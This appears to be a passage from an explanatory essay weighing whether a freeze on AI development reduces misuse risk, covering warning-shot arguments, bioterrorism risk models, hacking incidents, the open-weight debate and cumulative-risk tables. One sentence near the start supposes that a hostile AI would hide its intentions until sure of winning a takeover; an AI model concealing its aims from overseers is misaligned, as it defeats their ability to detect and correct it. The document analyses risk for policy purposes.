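Alexander expects small disasters to bring restrictions before large ones can happen, because voters and governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. On this view, AI will make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. For example, an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two, and governments will then panic and ban whatever they blame. Alexander expects a similar reaction to hacking after it causes billions of dollars in damage. The argument does not cover AI takeover, because a hostile AI would try to hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

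Alexander also gives the strongest counter-argument, that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that perhaps nobody would attempt one in the short time between the twofold and thousandfold improvements. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

If a freeze stopped development when models had only doubled the danger of misuse, there would be much more time for a small attack to serve as a warning before anyone had a model that increased the danger a thousandfold. This supports the claim that a freeze lowers the total risk.

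But Alexander's argument relies on governments being able to act after the warning. They could ban new open-weight models and tighten controls on DNA orders and laboratory equipment, but people would still have the model that had helped the attacker. If an existing model was already good enough for a much larger attack, safety over the next few years would depend on how quickly the controls on DNA orders and equipment worked.

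A small first attack might lead to new restrictions, but it could also inspire other attacks. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* warns that heavy media coverage of early incidents might spread the idea of AI-assisted bioterrorism, much as one mass shooting seems to encourage more.

The model in Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, can be used to estimate how often a warning would come first. It covers attacks by individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies the number of people who could make the virus without being stopped, the share of them who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would cause an epidemic. Righetti puts that last chance at about 20%, and the yearly chance of an epidemic without strong help from AI at 0.15%. Dividing 0.15% by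 20% gives about one capable attack every 130 years. With strong help from AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1%, or roughly one capable attack every 20 years.

On these figures, the first capable attack would have a one-in-five chance of starting an epidemic. If it failed, governments would get a warning, provided they noticed the attack. They might not, as Tokyo's authorities did not recognise Aum's 1993 release as a biological attack at the time. Clumsier attacks with less dangerous agents would probably come first and might also serve as warnings, so Alexander could well be right, though a warning is likely rather than certain.

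Hacking offers an early test of the forecast. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", the name people gave to a burst of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026, when the hacking risks of AI seemed to be arriving. Security teams were already straining to keep up when hackers apparently stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert points out that the cryptocurrency industry has always suffered large thefts, so the Binance case is poor evidence that AI has made matters worse.

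The response Lambert describes mostly put more people and money into patching software. Neither the voluntary American reviews nor China's draft export controls would take away models that people already have. This counts only slightly against Alexander, because it is unclear how much damage AI caused in October and a political reaction could take longer than a few weeks.

### Predictions about the first major attack

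Stephen Casper and colleagues also expect the first serious incident to shape policy and want people to think it through beforehand. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a biological, chemical or cyber attack. It makes nine falsifiable predictions.

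In an interview reported by Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper said the group thinks a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. The researchers count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some AI laws use similar thresholds.

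The prediction could be wrong, for example if attackers got past the safeguards of a closed model that experts had considered well protected. But the prediction is fairly safe, because most of the models an attacker would want to use fall into one of the two groups. "Poorly safeguarded" also needs to be defined in advance. Otherwise people could apply the label to any closed model after its safeguards failed.

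Which kind of model the attackers used matters a great deal for a freeze, because a company could fix or withdraw only a closed model. If attackers were equally likely to use either kind, better safeguards on closed models would deal with at most half of the danger, and less if some attackers switched to open ones. The prediction also doesn't estimate how likely a major attack is, or how likely it is to kill thousands of people rather than dozens. It therefore supports the view that a freeze would leave attackers a way to misuse models, but not any view about how dangerous that misuse would be.

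### Whether wide access helps defenders

Many technology companies argue in an open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that the best protection against misuse is to give defenders the same models as attackers. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the letter began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, and had 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined during the first weekend although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign the letter.

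The letter accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers to detect and simulate attacks. With open weights, many separate teams can look for flaws and fix them. Closed models are also risky because they can be stolen or fail in ways that outsiders don't see. If everybody depends on a few of them, one failure could affect a great many people at once.

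Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in is a good example of what the letter describes. So the models that a freeze leaves in circulation would help limit the harm from hacking as well as cause it.

The letter's argument is weaker for biology. In Anthropic's reply three days later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a sufficiently capable model might help people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while a defence would take several years even if everything went well. He gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. Amodei wants developers to test for this risk before release instead of assuming that defenders will win, and says that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models. Zhang goes further and argues that open weights favour attackers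 in general.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic competes with the companies that publish them. But Amodei has the better argument on biology, because the letter names no biological defence that works as quickly as a software patch.

The signatories opposed restrictions on open weights, not a training cap. If they are right, existing open-weight models are less dangerous than they seem, so it is more plausible that a freeze could contain misuse. But their argument also counts against the extended cap, because it would stop defenders from getting new open-weight models.

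### Small risks over a long freeze

MIRI's researchers think a halt might have to last for decades, which is long enough for a small yearly risk to add up to a substantial one. Suppose the chance that somebody uses an existing model to carry out a catastrophic attack is 0.2% each year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one such attack in 30 years would then be 1 − 0.998³⁰, or about 6%.

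If defences improve enough to halve the yearly chance every five years, the 30-year total falls to about 1.5%. The table adds two more invented cases. In one, the danger grows during the freeze because people get more out of existing models and laboratory work becomes easier. In the other, there is no freeze and better models raise the danger.

| Yearly chance of a catastrophic attack | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
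|---|---|
| Freeze: 0.2% throughout | 6% |
| Freeze: starts at 0.2%, halves every 5 years | 1.5% |
| Freeze: starts at 0.2%, doubles every 10 years | 18% |
| No freeze: 0.2% for 5 years, then 1% | 23% |

The risk is lower in all three cases with a freeze than in the case without one, but none of the three blocks the route. If a small yearly risk stays constant, the cumulative risk grows as the freeze gets longer. At 0.2% a year, it reaches about 18% after a century.

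If better defences keep halving the yearly chance every five years, the total risk never rises much above 1.5%, however long the freeze lasts. About three-quarters of that risk falls in the first ten years, so early defences prevent much more harm than equally good later ones.

The last row could also be wrong in either direction. If better models helped defenders more than attackers, the yearly chance without a freeze might fall below 0.2%, and the freeze would then raise the risk of misuse. The calculation shows how the claims are related, but we need evidence about attackers and defences to judge which row is closest to the truth.

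Some published estimates are similar. Righetti's estimate is 0.15% a year without strong help from AI, or about 4% over 30 years, and 1% a year with strong help, or about 26% over the same period. The higher estimate assumes an AI that would enable another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help them plan an attack. The Active Site trial found no sign of such a large effect in novices using models from mid-2025.

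These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% a year even without strong AI help, or from less than 1% to about 34% over 30 years. Six experts and five professional-standard forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1% a year without strong AI help and 0.6% with it.

In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* specifies that the forecasts were for 2028. Some of the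 risk exists without AI, so deleting every model would not eliminate it. A freeze that began before models had these abilities could prevent much of the increase, but one that began afterwards would leave it in place.

The broadest forecasts support the claim that slower progress lowers the total risk. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people, or over 800 million, die within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. The difference is only a rough guide to what a freeze would achieve, because the question covered loss of control as well as misuse and slow progress is not the same as a freeze. The 2% forecast also implies that a substantial risk would remain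 even with slow progress.

The panel was much more pessimistic about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The median expert also predicted that the yearly cybercrime losses Americans report to the FBI would more than double from their 2025 level by 2031, to $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.
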